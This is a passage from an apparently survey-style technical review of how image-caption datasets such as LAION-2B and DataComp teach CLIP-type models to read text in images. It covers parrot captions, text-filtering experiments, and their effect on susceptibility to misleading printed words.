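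Other researchers found the same dependence with different methods. Maini and colleagues covered the text in their 500 images with the average color of the surrounding pixels, rescored the images and discarded the lower-scoring half. This removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched the caption, compared with 76 of the 234 pairs without text. All of these pairs had passed LAION's original filter. *TikZero* (2025), a study of models that draw scientific figures from captions, reports a similar problem with using CLIP scores to grade the figures. When the researchers blanked out the text in the figures, models that could copy words from the caption kept 34–51% of their score, while most of the models that couldn't kept 61–78%.

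Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, used a simpler method in which they mirrored each image before scoring it with CLIP. OpenAI did not train CLIP on mirrored images, so it reads mirrored text poorly, but a mirrored dog still looks like a dog. The mirrored score worked better than the ordinary one for choosing training data.

Yu and colleagues also suspected that ordinary CLIP-score filtering discards many images of digits, because models trained on the filtered data were bad at recognizing digits. If so, the filter doesn't favor all images that contain text. For example, a house number in a street photograph is unlikely to be in the caption, so it does little to raise the score.

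### From one model to the next dataset

These findings suggest a feedback loop. CLIP learned to read from web images, and LAION's team then used it to choose which image-caption pairs to keep. This filtering favored captions that repeat visible text. Other researchers trained OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on the filtered dataset. If someone used OpenCLIP to filter the next dataset, the bias toward these captions could increase again.

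Some evidence suggests that OpenCLIP reads text in images better than OpenAI's CLIP. In a text-spotting test by Lin and colleagues, the mean similarity between image and word was 0.368 for OpenCLIP and 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, but similarities from separately trained models may not be on the same scale. Even if the difference is real, the amount of data could explain part of it, because LAION-2B has five times as many pairs as OpenAI's dataset.

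The last step of the loop is so far mostly hypothetical. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how a later dataset, DataComp-1B, went through the same kind of filter. Its makers, like LAION's, scored the data with an OpenAI model rather than one trained on LAION, so both datasets inherited the biases of OpenAI's CLIP models, and those biases could not build up from one dataset to the next.

DataComp-1B consists of about 1.3 billion image-caption pairs filtered from a pool of 12.8 billion. *DataComp* (2023) reports the pool's CLIP scores, image sizes, caption lengths and languages. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often its captions repeat words shown in the images, before or after filtering. Such a count would be the most direct test of whether the filter raises the share of these captions. *HYPE* (2024), which proposes another filter and shows examples from DataComp's smallest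 pool, notes that images with higher CLIP scores tend to contain text, but it bases this on an impression of sample images and not on a measurement.

### Captions written by machines

Many newer datasets replace or supplement alt text with captions from a vision-language model. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest public example, in which a LLaVA-type model wrote new captions for all of DataComp-1B. Such a model can reproduce text in an image only to the extent that its CLIP encoder captures it.

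The new captions are much longer than the originals, with a mean length of 49.4 compared with 10.2. They also quote text that web authors had no reason to mention. For example, the web caption for a photograph of a race named the racetrack, while the new caption includes the name "Lucas" on one car and the numbers on two others. The new caption for an image of a slice of cake includes the website name in the watermark.

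Recaptioning could therefore increase the share of captions that repeat at least one word from the image, while making the repeated words a smaller part of each caption. Three shared words make up 30% of a caption with ten distinct words and 6% of one with 49. The watermark example also suggests that when a caption quotes unrelated text, training no longer encourages the encoder to ignore that text. These are inferences from caption lengths and a few examples, since there appears to be no published count for a recaptioned dataset.

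New captions don't always replace the old ones in training either. When Li and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on the new captions alone, it reached 36.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.7% when trained on the original captions alone. Their main models used the original caption 80% of the time, so most of the repetition in the web captions remained.

How often model-written captions repeat the text in an image depends partly on the captioning model's instructions. *Harmonizing Visual Text Comprehension and Generation* (2024) describes about 102,000 new captions for LAION images, which Google's Gemini Pro wrote under instructions to pay special attention to text. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, the captioning model for Z-Image reads all the text in an image before writing the caption. Qwen-Image's developers record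 the text in a separate field from the visual description. The first two methods should increase repetition. Qwen-Image's method could reduce it if the training program used only the description.

These datasets are mainly for training image generators, which need captions that spell out the words on a shop sign to learn to draw it. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images with machine-written captions, also included reading text among the five criteria for choosing its captioning model. For a contrastive model, the same captions would make reading more useful for matching images to captions.

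Some dataset builders also filter images by the text in them. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) sorted 39 million images into ten groups by a text-recognition score and excluded five groups in the middle and lower range, where the text was mostly scribbled or very small. Almost 92% of the images were in the lowest group, which the researchers kept. Images in that group can still contain text, so the figure can't be compared with the 54.6% of LAION-2B images that contain text.

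### From counts to causes

The LAION counts can't directly explain why the apple with the "iPod" note fooled CLIP, because that model predates LAION-2B and was used to select its data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can count how many of its captions repeat visible text. Many probably do, judging by other web data, but the share could be closer to CC12M's than to LAION-2B's.

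The counts show that reading would have been useful on roughly a third of the pairs for models trained on LAION-2B, but they don't establish that those pairs are why the models follow text. The loss formula implies that a rare kind of pair can have more influence than a common kind that the encoder already matches.

LAION-2B has more images with text than CC12M, captions that repeat more of that text, and over 200 times as many image-caption pairs. If a model trained on LAION-2B were more susceptible to text in images than one trained on CC12M, any of these differences could be responsible. To separate their effects, researchers have to train models on subsets of the same size from one dataset that differ only in how many images contain text, or only in how much of that text the captions repeat.

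## Training with and without images that contain text

In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) trained some CLIP models on a full dataset and others on the same dataset without the images that contain text, then tested them all with misleading words in images. The models trained without those images resisted the misleading words almost completely.

The collection had 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. Most came from Apple's own web crawl, and the rest from licensed data and public datasets such as CC12M. CRAFT, a program that marks where text is without reading it, found text in about 40% of the images. The team therefore sorted images by whether they contained text, not by whether the caption repeated it. They compared four training sets:

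| Training set | Pairs | Images with text | Passes through the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.1 billion | about 40% | 10 |
| Random subset | 0.7 billion | about 40% | 16 |
| Filtered | 0.7 billion | none detected | 16 |
| Blurred | 1.1 billion | about 40%, with the text blurred | 10 |

Each image in the blurred set was shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and the marked areas were blurred until people could no longer read the words. The captions stayed the same.

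The main models used ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision encoder that divides an image into 16-by-16-pixel squares. Each trained for 340,000 steps on about 32,000 pairs per step, for a total of roughly 11 billion pairs, counting repeats. Models with smaller training sets went through them more times, so all the models got the same amount of training.

### A test with easily confused names

To measure susceptibility, the team built ImageNet-Atr (ImageNet with Adversarial Text Regions) from the 50,000 evaluation images of ImageNet. For each of the 1,000 categories, they chose the wrong name that a model would most easily confuse with the right one. A program then printed this wrong name at a random position on every image in the category. In the paper's example, CLIP recognises a duck until someone adds the word "goose" to the image.

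The team used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 to choose which wrong names to use, so that the test wouldn't be fitted to their own models. They ran it on 1% of the images and noted which wrong categories it predicted. If it made no mistakes on a category, they used the other category whose name had the most similar text vector, with each name's vector averaged over 80 phrasings such as "a photo of".

One percent is only 500 images for 1,000 categories. OpenAI's model classifies about 68% of ImageNet correctly, so it probably made around 160 mistakes on these images. If so, at least five in six of the wrong names must come from the similarity between names rather than from the model's actual mistakes.

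Either way, the test is demanding. A picture of a duck is already fairly similar to "goose", so printing "goose" on it can cause an error with a smaller change in similarity than "taxi" would need on a picture of a clock. The classifier also chooses among all 1,000 categories, and any wrong answer counts as an error, even one that is neither the object nor the printed word.

### Filtering removed almost all of the gap

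| Model and training set | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, all pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% | 32.9 |
| ViT-B/16, random subset | 68.18% | 35.72% | 32.5 |
| ViT-B/16, filtered | 70.77% | 68.78% | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16, blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 22.6 |
| ViT-L/14, all pairs | 75.99% | 41.50% | 34.5 |
| ViT-L/14, random subset | 75.13% | 40.94% | 34.2 |
| ViT-L/14, filtered | 76.29% | 74.55% | 1.7 |

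ViT-L/14 is a larger encoder, which the team trained to see whether the effect depends on model size. It doesn't seem to.

The random subset is the key control because filtering does more than remove images with text. It also shrinks the training set by more than a third and makes the model go through the remaining pairs 16 times instead of ten. If Cao and colleagues had compared only the filtered and full sets, any of these changes could have explained the result. The random subset is as small as the filtered one and is repeated as often, but it still includes images with text. Training on it gave an attacked accuracy within 0.01 points of the full set's, so the smaller size and extra passes explain essentially none of the improvement.

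The filtered model had more practice at recognising objects, but this probably doesn't explain why it was harder to mislead than the random-subset model. All of its training images were free of text, compared with about 60% of the random-subset model's. However, when trained on all pairs, the larger ViT-L/14 did better on clean images than the filtered ViT-B/16, by 75.99% to 70.77%, yet scored only 41.50% under attack, compared with 68.78% for the filtered model.

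A printed word can also cause mistakes by covering part of the object. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests of typographic attacks for ignoring this. ImageNet-Atr has no control images with, say, a meaningless string in the same place. But the filtered models lost only about two points on the same test, so covered objects are unlikely to account for much of the 33 points that the unfiltered models lost.

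OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 68.35% on the clean images and 31.65% under attack, so Apple's unfiltered models were not unusually susceptible. Their slight advantage may come from the use of OpenAI's model to choose the wrong names.

The training losses also suggest that the unfiltered models used text to match images and captions. Cao and colleagues measured the loss on 100 batches from the full collection and 100 batches without text. The model trained on all pairs had a lower loss on the batches that included images with text, so those pairs were easier for it to match. The models trained on filtered or blurred images had a higher loss on those batches.

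Comparing losses between models is less informative. On the text-free batches, the mean loss was 0.80 for the filtered model, 0.87 for the model trained on all pairs and 1.81 for the random-subset model. Yet the random-subset model was only half a point worse on ImageNet than the model trained on all pairs. Its loss was probably high because the batches came from the training collection, and it was not trained on about a third of those pairs. The filtered model was trained on every text-free pair 16 times, which could by itself explain why its loss was the lowest.

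### Why blurring helped less

Blurring raised accuracy on attacked images by 10 points, while filtering raised it by 33. This gap suggests that legible text in the training images was not the only reason the models were misled, or that the blur left some of the text legible.

The text detector, CRAFT, may have missed some text. Images in which it detected only part of the text can explain the difference. If it found the title on a book cover but missed the author's name, filtering removed the whole cover, whereas blurring left the name legible, and the caption may well have repeated it. Images whose text CRAFT missed completely can't account for the difference, because they would be in both the filtered and the blurred set.

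Cao and colleagues don't report how much text CRAFT missed, but other programs have known weaknesses. *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (2023), whose method removes pairs when the caption matches text in the image, reports failures mainly with text that isn't in English. Lin and colleagues found that their program performed poorly on images containing more than 100 separate words, which make up about 2% of LAION-2B. Both programs also have to recognise the words, which is harder than finding them, so CRAFT may have missed less text.

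But even a small share of missed text could matter at this scale. If 5% of the roughly 410 million images with text kept one legible word that the caption repeated, the model would still have about 20 million pairs to learn reading from, and would train on each one ten times.

Another possible reason is that the captions still named the hidden words. A caption might read "Everton Mints 150g Jar" while the jar's label is blurred. The encoder can't learn to read from a blurred label, but it can lower its loss by using whatever traces remain, such as word length or the outlines of very large letters. This explains fairly well why blurring didn't improve clean accuracy, since many captions included information that the images no longer contained. It explains susceptibility less well, because a model trained only on blurred text shouldn't be able to link a sharply printed "goose" to its meaning.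 Text that the blurring missed seems a better explanation for the remaining gap. A text-spotting test on the blurred model would have helped settle this, because a model that had learned from missed text should still be able to match a printed word to its name.

### Measuring reading directly

Lin and colleagues ran such a test on smaller models, though they didn't attack them. They drew subsets of 3 million and 12 million pairs from LAION-2B, with either a random mix of images, only images without detected text, or only images with text. On each subset they trained ViT-B and ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

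| Training images | ResNet-50, 3 million | ViT-B, 3 million | ResNet-50, 12 million | ViT-B, 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 20.4% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| Without text | 22.8% | 16.2% | 40.9% | 37.0% |
| Only with text | 7.1% | 5.2% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Removing images with text improved clean accuracy in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 5.6 points, so Apple's gain on clean images was probably not specific to its private data. But the gain may shrink as models grow. Compared with training on all pairs, filtering added 2.1 points to the accuracy of Apple's ViT-B/16 but only 0.3 points to that of its ViT-L/14.

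For the spotting test, the team drew single words from LAION captions on blank backgrounds, in four combinations of black, white and grey. They then averaged the cosine similarity between each picture and its word. Among these LAION models, the ones trained only on images with text scored highest. The team gives exact scores for a parallel experiment with 3 million pairs from CC12M:

| Training images from CC12M | ResNet-50: ImageNet | ResNet-50: spotting | ViT-B: ImageNet | ViT-B: spotting |
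|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 20.5% | 0.186 | 14.2% | 0.127 |
| Without text | 20.6% | 0.121 | 15.1% | 0.096 |
| Only with text | 16.1% | 0.220 | 11.3% | 0.148 |

Models trained on images without text scored lower on spotting text than models trained on a random mix of images, but they recognised objects at least as well. This is what one would expect if models learn to read from images that contain text.

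Training only on images with text harmed object recognition much less with CC12M than with LAION-2B. Compared with training on a random mix, it lowered ResNet-50's score by 4.4 points with CC12M and 13.3 points with LAION-2B. Every image in both subsets had text, so the share of images with text can't explain the difference. Caption repetition could explain it, since LAION-2B captions repeat more of the text in their images. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

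Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model without text. They removed every LAION-2B image with detected text, kept the pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a sufficient score for visual appeal, and dropped near-duplicates. This left 107 million pairs. They compared the resulting model with several released ones, including two trained on unfiltered pools from DataComp:

| Model | Training pairs | Spotting score | ImageNet accuracy |
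|---|---|---|---|
| Text-free LAION model | 107 million | 0.163 | 52.6% |
| DataComp, medium pool | 128 million | 0.268 | 17.6% |
| DataComp, large pool | 1.28 billion | 0.338 | 45.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 0.317 | 63.3% |
| OpenCLIP | about 2 billion | 0.368 | 66.6% |

The text-free model has the lowest spotting score, but it also trained on the least data, so comparing it only with CLIP and OpenCLIP would show little about the effect of training without text. The model trained on DataComp's medium pool is a better comparison because it had a similar number of pairs. It was far worse at recognising objects, yet its spotting score was much higher. A weak model or a small dataset alone therefore doesn't explain the text-free model's low score.

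The difference in ImageNet accuracy between the text-free model and CLIP is weak evidence of how removing text affects accuracy, because CLIP trained on almost four times as many pairs. When Apple held the amount of training fixed, filtering raised accuracy.

The spotting scores don't show how similar each picture is to the wrong words, so a score of 0.163 could mean that the model still reads a little, or it could be close to what any unrelated word would get. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their detector missed some text and that some captions in the filtered set still repeat words from the images, so a little reading ability would not be surprising. A more informative measure would have been how often a picture of a word was more similar to that word than to any other.

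### Which images teach a model to read

Filtering by detected text also discards many images that could help a model to recognise objects. Maini and colleagues measured how useful different kinds of pairs are by starting from 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, adding one kind of pair at a time, and testing how well the model recognised ten categories. They averaged the results over three training runs:

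| Kind of pair added | Change in accuracy per million pairs added (paper's scale) |
|---|---|
| Photograph of the object, no text | +0.23 |
| Photograph of the object with unrelated text | +0.24 |
| Photograph of the object with text from the caption | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture with text from the caption | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture, no text | −0.80 |

Text in an image made little difference if the picture showed what the caption described. Pairs in which only the text matched the caption did as much harm as pairs in which nothing matched. Judged by clean accuracy alone, there is no reason to discard a picture of a wine bottle just because its label has text on it, and Apple's filter probably removed many useful pictures.

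Before testing the photographs of objects, Maini and colleagues added 90,000 pairs with matching text but no matching object to the training data. They found that without those pairs, the model easily treated text as noise, which would have made the comparison pointless. This suggests, as the loss formula does, that a model learns to read mainly from pairs it can't match in any other way, such as book covers.

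If this holds at a larger scale, removing only the pairs whose image and caption are linked solely by text in the image might protect a model almost as well as removing every image with text. The filter by Maini and colleagues, which covers the text in images and then rescores them, works roughly this way. On 64 million LAION pairs, it raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%, compared with 29.1% for a filter that removes every pair whose caption repeats the text. Maini and colleagues didn't test the models with misleading text, so nobody knows whether their filter also makes models less susceptible to it.

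### What else the filter changes

Apple's result is strong evidence that training on images that contain text makes models more susceptible, but it doesn't establish how. Filtering out a photograph of a labelled jar removes the lettering, a caption that may repeat it, and an example of what jars look like. Lower susceptibility after filtering fits the hypotheses about text share, caption repetition and reading ability equally well.

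The result shows that a lack of conflicting examples isn't enough to make a model susceptible, contrary to one version of the missing-conflicts hypothesis. Images with unrelated text, such as website names on photographs, could teach a model to ignore misleading words, but filtering removes these images too. The models trained on filtered data saw almost none of them and still resisted the attack. A lack of conflicting examples could still matter for a model that has learned to read.

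Filtering removes almost all images of some kinds, including posters, packaging, book covers and screenshots. The remaining photographs may resemble ImageNet more closely, which could account for part of the gain in clean accuracy. The blurred set keeps these kinds of image, so in principle it is a better test of the effect of the lettering itself. With that set, the improvement under attack was only 10 points. How much of the other 23 points comes from lettering depends on how much text the blur left legible.

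The filtered models may also resist the attack because they can't read. Cao and colleagues accept that possibility, but they never ran a text-spotting test to check whether the models could still read. They regard reading as a separate problem from recognising objects and would leave it to a separate text reader, even for cases such as the title on a book cover. This works for a system that only needs to name objects, but it is less suitable for an encoder inside a generative model that has to answer questions about signs and labels. Lin and colleagues found that models trained without text in their images do worse on tasks that require reading.

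Images with text can also teach a model to read when it trains without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) filtered web images for text and trained encoders on the images alone. An encoder trained on only the 1.3% of images that passed the strictest filter did better on questions about text and charts than a CLIP model trained with captions on the full data. This experiment used a different training objective, however, and included no typographic attacks. Apple's filter would have removed what a model can learn from the images themselves, as well as from their captions.

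Apple hasn't released most of its data, so outsiders can't count how many captions repeated the text or check what CRAFT missed. Cao and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random starting points. That matters little for the main result, because a difference of about 33 points appeared at two model sizes and the two unfiltered sets gave almost identical results at each size. But the 0.3-point gain in clean accuracy with ViT-L/14 could easily be chance.

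Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on public data and then attacked the models. Later papers on defenses, such as *Dyslexify* (2025) and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), alter models after training. Westerhoff and colleagues attacked many released models trained on different datasets, but those datasets differ in much more than text. Lin and colleagues have released their text-free LAION model and its training data, so it would be easy to run a first check by testing the model on photographs with misleading labels.

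## Varying how far captions repeat the text

Apple's filter removed images with text, so it also removed the captions that repeated the text. To find out which mattered, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on sets in which every image contained text, and varied only how much the captions repeated it. When the captions didn't repeat the text, the models recognised objects about as well as models trained on an ordinary mix of images. When the captions took at least 30% of their words from the image, the models recognised very little.

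### Three million images that all contain text

The team started with the LAION-2B images in which their program had found text, and chose pairs by CoTR, the share of a caption's distinct words that also appear in the image. One set of 3 million pairs had a CoTR of zero, so no caption shared an exact word with its image. Four other sets had a CoTR of at least 30%, at least 50%, at least 80% and exactly 100%. In the supplement to their preprint, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 million pairs. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was as follows:

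| Training images | ResNet-50, 3 million | ViT-B, 3 million | ResNet-50, 12 million | ViT-B, 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix | 20.4% | 13.1% | 36.0% | 31.4% |
| All with text, CoTR 0 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| All with text, CoTR at least 30% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| All with text, CoTR at least 50% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| All with text, CoTR at least 80% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
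| All with text, CoTR 100% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

With a CoTR of zero, all four models came within 1.2 points of the same model trained on a random mix. Only about 55% of LAION-2B images contain text, so nearly doubling the share of images with text did very little harm as long as the captions didn't repeat that text. Lin and colleagues conclude that parrot captions lower the quality of training data more than text in images does.

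The comparison with the random mix slightly understates the harm done by text, because about a third of that mix consists of parrot captions, which presumably lower its score. The sets with text but no repetition scored 3.0 to 6.8 points lower than the text-free sets from the previous section. Raising the CoTR from zero to at least 30% lowered scores by another 10.3 to 29.4 points. Some of the first drop may also come from repetition, since a caption counts as having a CoTR of zero if the program misreads the only word it shares with the image.

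The reason repetition did so much damage is less clear. The loss formula suggests that reading displaced other learning. In the sets with a high CoTR, every pair has a cue the encoder can use by reading, as in the planted-number experiments of Bleeker and colleagues, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to learn about objects. But the pairs may also have contained little information about objects. If every word of a caption appears in the image, the caption may just be the title on a book cover, which doesn't help an encoder learn what a dog looks like.

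Maini and colleagues' experiment on the usefulness of different image-caption pairs favors the simpler explanation that the model had little to learn from the images. In their experiment, captions that repeated the text in the image did harm only when the picture didn't show what the caption described. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so each useless pair took up training time that could have gone to a useful one.

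Selecting LAION pairs by CoTR changes the kind of image selected as well as the amount of repetition. Lin and colleagues found that larger text is more likely to appear in the caption, so images with a high CoTR probably have larger lettering and less room for anything else. Groups of similar images with many parrot captions include posters, book covers, advertisements and slides, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. The results support the claim that parrot captions, as they occur in LAION-2B, are poor training data for recognising objects, but they don't show that adding the word "lemon" to the caption of a labelled jar would make a model worse at recognising jars.

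### More repetition did not mean better reading

Raising the CoTR, so that captions repeated more of the text in the images, did not strengthen text spotting. Lin and colleagues tested this with pictures of single words on blank backgrounds and with a million LAION images whose CLIP scores depended heavily on repeated words. The models trained on 12 million pairs gave the same result on the blank-background test.

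The team suggests that caption length may be responsible, because captions with a high CoTR tend to be shorter. Two of their examples show how this could work. The caption "Be Mine Wall Clock" belongs to an image with the words "Be Mine", so its CoTR is 50%. The caption for a license plate frame has 11 distinct words, of which only "Denver" and "Broncos" appear in the image, so its CoTR is 18%. Each pair gives the encoder two words to read, even though the first CoTR is almost three times the second. CoTR measures what share of the caption a model could get by reading, not how much reading practice the pair provides.

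Diminishing returns could also play a part. Once an encoder can pick out the right caption by reading one distinctive word, the loss is already low, and more repeated words can reduce it only slightly. Lin and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Testing theirs would require comparing sets with different CoTRs but equally long captions.

A different way of choosing pairs did produce better text spotting. For each LAION image, the team already had the CLIP score before and after inpainting the text. They built sets according to how far the score fell, using either the removal of all text or the removal of only the words shared with the caption. ResNet-50 reached the following ImageNet accuracy after training on 3 million pairs:

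| Fall in CLIP score | After removing all text | After removing only repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| None (the score rose) | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| At least 0 | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| At least 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| At least 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| At least 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Models trained on these sets were better at spotting text than those trained on the CoTR sets, and their object recognition got worse as the drop in score grew. Pairs in the bottom right cell had a mean score of 0.380 before removal, so they averaged 0.08 or less without the repeated words, which means that OpenAI's CLIP found almost no match between the caption and the rest of the image.

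How far the score falls when the text is removed is a better guide than CoTR to whether the text was the only link between image and caption. For example, the caption "apple" can have a CoTR of 100% if the picture shows an apple labelled "apple". Removing the label would lower the score only moderately, because the fruit still matches the caption, whereas a book cover would lose nearly all of its score without its text. CoTR also counts words that the text detector can read but that may be too small for CLIP. Removing a word that CLIP can't read should hardly change the score.

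This fits the earlier finding by Maini and colleagues that a model learned to use text mainly when text was the only link between image and caption in some of its training pairs. Learning to read seems to depend on how much the match between image and caption relies on the text, which the share of repeated words in the caption measures only roughly. However, the selection is slightly circular because it used OpenAI's CLIP to pick pairs whose text CLIP itself could read well. The sets may therefore contain especially clear lettering or words that are easy for CLIP-type models to read.

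The supplement's results for 12 million pairs show the same pattern. When removing all text lowered the score by at least 0.3, ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.6%, compared with 32.7% when removing the text raised the score. Its table for repeated words at 12 million pairs has the same figures as the one for 3 million pairs, apparently by mistake, so it adds no evidence.

### The trade-off in BLIP

Because spotting single words on a blank background is a narrow test of reading, Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a vision-language model that can match images with text, write captions and answer questions. They trained it for ten passes (epochs) through each set of 3 million pairs, then trained it further on each task before testing it.

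Some tasks require reading. TextVQA has questions about the text in photographs, and TextCaps requires captions that take the text into account. Other tasks use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which reading is rarely necessary. The captioning scores use CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with captions written by people and gives more weight to informative phrases. Higher scores are better and can exceed 100. The retrieval figure is the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

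| Pretraining images | TextVQA (% correct) | TextCaps captioning | COCO captioning | COCO text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 13.65 | 41.5 | 116.2 | 49.96 |
| All with text, CoTR 0 | 13.97 | 44.6 | 116.3 | 49.55 |
| Random mix | 15.36 | 53.7 | 115.6 | 48.91 |
| All with text, any CoTR | 19.05 | 92.1 | 108.9 | 42.89 |
| All with text, CoTR at least 30% | 19.28 | 96.9 | 104.9 | 37.78 |
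| All with text, CoTR 100% | 18.47 | 91.3 | 101.2 | 33.55 |

Training BLIP only on images with text, rather than only on images without it, improved its reading. Its TextVQA score rose from 13.65 to 19.05, and its TextCaps captioning score more than doubled. But its score on COCO retrieval, which tests matching ordinary photographs with captions, fell by seven points.

When the captions didn't repeat the text in the images (the row for a CoTR of zero), BLIP learned hardly any more about reading from three million images full of text than from three million images without text. The TextVQA scores differ by only 0.3 points. This is good evidence that models learn to read from captions that repeat the text, rather than from the presence of text alone, although it concerns BLIP and not a purely contrastive model.

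The BLIP results also help to explain why reading didn't improve steadily with CoTR. The TextVQA score rises by 5.3 points between a CoTR of zero and one of at least 30%, then stays between 18 and 20 for all higher thresholds. COCO retrieval keeps getting worse as the CoTR rises, so repetition beyond the 30% threshold hurts retrieval with almost no improvement in reading.

Models do worse even on reading tasks when the training data contains too little besides text. BLIP had its best TextVQA score, 21.06, after training on pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.2 when all text was removed. With a minimum fall of 0.3, TextVQA dropped to 18.44 and COCO retrieval to 26.64. Answering questions about text in an image can also require recognising objects, such as the shop door below a sign.

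The random mix is a reasonable compromise by these measures. The model trained on it scored only about one point lower on COCO retrieval than the model trained on the text-free set, and it scored much higher on TextCaps retrieval, at 56.3 compared with 31.8. Removing all images with text to improve object recognition would therefore sacrifice a lot of reading ability for a small gain, at least with BLIP at this scale.

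None of these tasks shows whether BLIP follows text when it shouldn't. In TextVQA, the text in the image usually contains the answer, so following it is correct. BLIP was also trained further on each task, so the scores reflect how much pretraining helped it learn the task, not just what it could read before that training.

### Filters that target repetition

Two filters for large datasets target image text that the caption repeats, so they can reduce this repetition without discarding every image that contains text. Their developers wanted to improve object recognition and didn't mention typographic attacks as a goal.

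*Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, by Radenovic and colleagues at Meta, describes a filter that directly compares the text in an image with the caption. A text-recognition program extracts the text, and the filter discards the image-caption pair if the program's confidence is at least 80% and at least five of the recognised characters match the caption. Two other rules, which mainly remove product descriptions, keep only captions that describe an object in some detail and contain an action, such as "chasing".

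Radenovic and colleagues applied the rules to LAION-2B one after another and trained a ViT-B/32 model at each stage. The rules about captions left 642 million pairs, and the text rule then removed 204 million of them, or 32%. Each model trained on 4 billion pairs, counting repeats.

| Training set | Pairs | ImageNet | COCO text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B after basic cleaning | 1.98 billion | 60.8% | 33.7% |
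| Both caption rules | 642 million | 58.7% | 35.9% |
| Both caption rules and the text rule | 438 million | 61.5% | 37.6% |
| CLIP score of at least 0.35 instead | 440 million | 52.5% | 29.8% |

The text rule improved ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points and improved all four retrieval measures in the study. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer having to learn both what text looks like and what it means. They did not train on a random subset of the same size for comparison, so the smaller set and the extra passes through it could have contributed. Apple's random subset suggests that these two factors make little difference.

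The set in the last row has almost exactly as many pairs, yet its ImageNet accuracy is nine points lower. Choosing pairs by a high CLIP score probably favors repeated text, as the inpainting test suggests, while the text rule removes it. The two sets also keep different kinds of captions, so repetition may account for only part of the gap.

A filter that removes all parrot captions also discards useful pictures, such as a bottle of wine with "vintage" on its label and the caption "vintage wine". Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to keep such pictures. It covers the text in each image before computing the CLIP score, then discards the lower-scoring half of the pairs. Training uses the original images, with their text visible.

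The wine bottle has a good chance of passing because it still looks like a bottle of wine without its label. A book cover with its title masked usually fails. T-MARS only has to find the text, not read it, so this step takes about a tenth of the computation that text recognition would.

| Filter | LAION, 64 million pairs: ImageNet | DataComp, 128 million pairs: ImageNet | DataComp: average over all tasks |
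|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| CLIP score | 20.1% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Five matching characters | 23.1% | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 25.8% | 33.0% | 36.1% |

The LAION column shows results for ViT-B/32. Ranking LAION pairs by ordinary CLIP score and keeping the best half gave slightly worse results than no filter, so the gain from T-MARS must come from covering the text before scoring. On DataComp's pool, which nobody had filtered by CLIP score, the ordinary score helped a great deal, but covering the text first helped more. For DataComp, T-MARS used a fixed threshold of 0.281 instead of keeping half the pairs, which left 25 million pairs.

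The gain also grew with the amount of data, from 0.9 points on 2 million LAION pairs to 6.1 points on 64 million (both with ResNet-50). As a percentage of the accuracy without a filter, however, it shrank from 37% to 23%, so it is hard to predict how much T-MARS would help with billions of pairs.

The filters leave different kinds of repetition in the data. In the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted by hand, both filters removed over 90% of the pairs in which only the text matched the caption. Of the pairs in which both the scene and the text matched, T-MARS kept 48% and the five-character rule kept 22%. After T-MARS, about one in five of the remaining pairs still had text that matched the caption, but in only about 3% was the text the only match, down from 21% before filtering.

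The five-character rule may work less well on a large dataset than these figures suggest. It removed about 35% of the hand-sorted pairs but only 13.6% of the larger LAION pools that Maini and colleagues used for training. Radenovic and colleagues removed 32% with a similar rule, though from a set they had already filtered by caption. If the lower figure is right, most parrot captions would have stayed in the training data, and we could learn little from the trained model about what happens without them.

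Neither study reports testing its models on images with misleading text added. Radenovic and colleagues evaluated their final models on 29 classification, retrieval and question-answering tasks. The closest to such a test is Hateful Memes, in which models judge pictures with text printed on them, but that text is part of the meme and not a false label. Maini and colleagues tested their models on six variations of ImageNet, including sketches and unusual photographs, but none with misleading words. Meta has released Radenovic and colleagues' final models, so anyone could test them this way. But those models also learned from another vision model and used a modified loss, so the results would not isolate the effect of the filter.

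### What an attack test would have to compare

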